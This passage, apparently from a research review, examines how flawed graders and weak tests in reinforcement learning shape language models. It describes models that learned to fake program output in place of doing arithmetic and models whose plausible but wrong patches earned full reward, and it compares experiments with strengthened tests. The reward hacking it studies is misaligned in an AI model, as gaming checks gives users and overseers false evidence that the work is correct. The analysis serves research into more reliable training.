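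The last two errors reward different habits, though they look equally crude. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the sum properly, but those that learned to write "python" imitated a program and then invented its output, so the reward trained them out of doing arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends largely on how often the model already shows the rewarded habit and whether attempts with that habit are more or less accurate than average. A common habit that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse, while a rare one tends to disappear.

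A grader's false positive rate before training is a poor guide to how much its errors will harm the model. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first, but the models did worse because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

A resource-intensive gold reference can still help if the trainer uses it on only some training steps. Using it on one step in ten prevented most of the harm in the cases that had levelled off, but the case that collapsed needed it on every second step.

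### Reported gains from stronger tests

Results on contest problems are more encouraging than the MBPP experiment. HardTests (He et al.) reports that its better tests led to large improvements after reinforcement learning. EvolveCoder (Ruan et al.) reports that training on its strengthened tests raised Qwen3-4B's average on four benchmarks by 4.2 points. That gain is measured against the model before training, so it includes the benefit of training itself, not just of stronger tests. The paper's more relevant finding is that additional rounds of strengthening the tests produced better models.

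For repository tasks, the closest counterpart to Zhang's experiment is *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Liu, Wang and colleagues had an agent write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 tasks from three training collections, and such a patch earned full reward on 5,351 of them. They strengthened the tests on most of those 5,351 tasks, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks with either the old tests or the new ones.

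The model trained on the new tests led at every comparison. After 200 steps it solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks used for evaluation, while the other model never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. A gap of at least 3.6 points is large for this kind of experiment, but it comes from one run of each version. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the standard deviation between seeds on the same benchmark was one to two points, so chance could account for part of the gap. The repeated lead during training adds limited evidence, because all the comparisons come from the same two runs.

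The model trained with the new tests had the better final score but looked worse during training. Liu and colleagues stop using a task once all eight attempts at it have passed. By step 250, this had happened for 40.9% of the tasks under the old tests and 29.0% under the new ones. The researchers attribute the difference to wrong patches that the old tests had accepted, though any new tests that reject correct patches would also contribute. Training reward was also a misleading measure of dataset quality in the SWE-Gym runs. The filtered set, which leaves out the never-solved tasks, had a higher reward than the original and audited sets, but training on it gave no average gain over the original set on the benchmarks.

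### What could reconcile the results

| | MBPP | SWE-Gym, added tests | *Arctic-SWE*, strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, in parameters | 1.5 billion | 9 billion | 4 billion |
| Tasks on which the old tests had accepted an apparently wrong program | 77 of 250 | 224 of 512 | All 4,889 |
| Tasks with new tests | 250 | 143 | 4,889 |
| Training steps compared | 400 | 80 | Up to 350 |
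| Runs of each version | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Gain on held-out tasks, in points | 0.20 | −0.1 and +1.1 | At least 3.6 |

The choice of tasks is probably an important part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues used only tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong patch, so the new tests could help on every task. In the other two experiments, most tasks either had no known problem or received no new tests, which would dilute any benefit.

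Their rule for dropping tasks may also have magnified the effect. If eight wrong patches pass, the rule permanently removes the task from the training set, and the model never gets a chance to learn the correct fix. Stronger tests prevent this. In the MBPP and SWE-Gym experiments, the model would learn nothing from the same group at that step, but it would see the task again later.

The errors may also differ between short functions and repositories. A mistake in a ten-line Python function tends to be specific to that task, so rewarding it teaches nothing that carries over to other tasks. In a repository, weak tests may reward a general habit, such as fixing only the example in the issue and ignoring the rest of the code. A habit rewarded on thousands of tasks is more like the trigger words that Egashira and colleagues used. This is a guess, since neither repository experiment measured whether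 such habits spread during training.

Training length could also matter, since the SWE-Gym model had little time to respond to the new tests in 80 steps. But false positives did not increase in Zhang's longer runs either, so more training alone is probably not enough to raise them. Nobody has run the MBPP comparison on a large model, which might be better at exploiting gaps in the tests.

The results on false negatives also seem to conflict. In the arithmetic experiments, rejecting correct answers only delayed learning, but in SWE-Gym, removing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes produced the clearest gain. The effect may depend on whether the model can learn to avoid the rejection. A model whose English answers earn nothing can switch to Chinese, as Qwen did, and then carry on learning arithmetic. Unfair repository tests might require a certain sentence in one task and a certain function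 name in the next, so no general change in behaviour would satisfy them all. Delay also would not explain why the models trained on the original SWE-Gym tasks got worse. Their average score on a separate set of 100 development tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80. At that step, the models trained on audited tasks averaged 53.0%.
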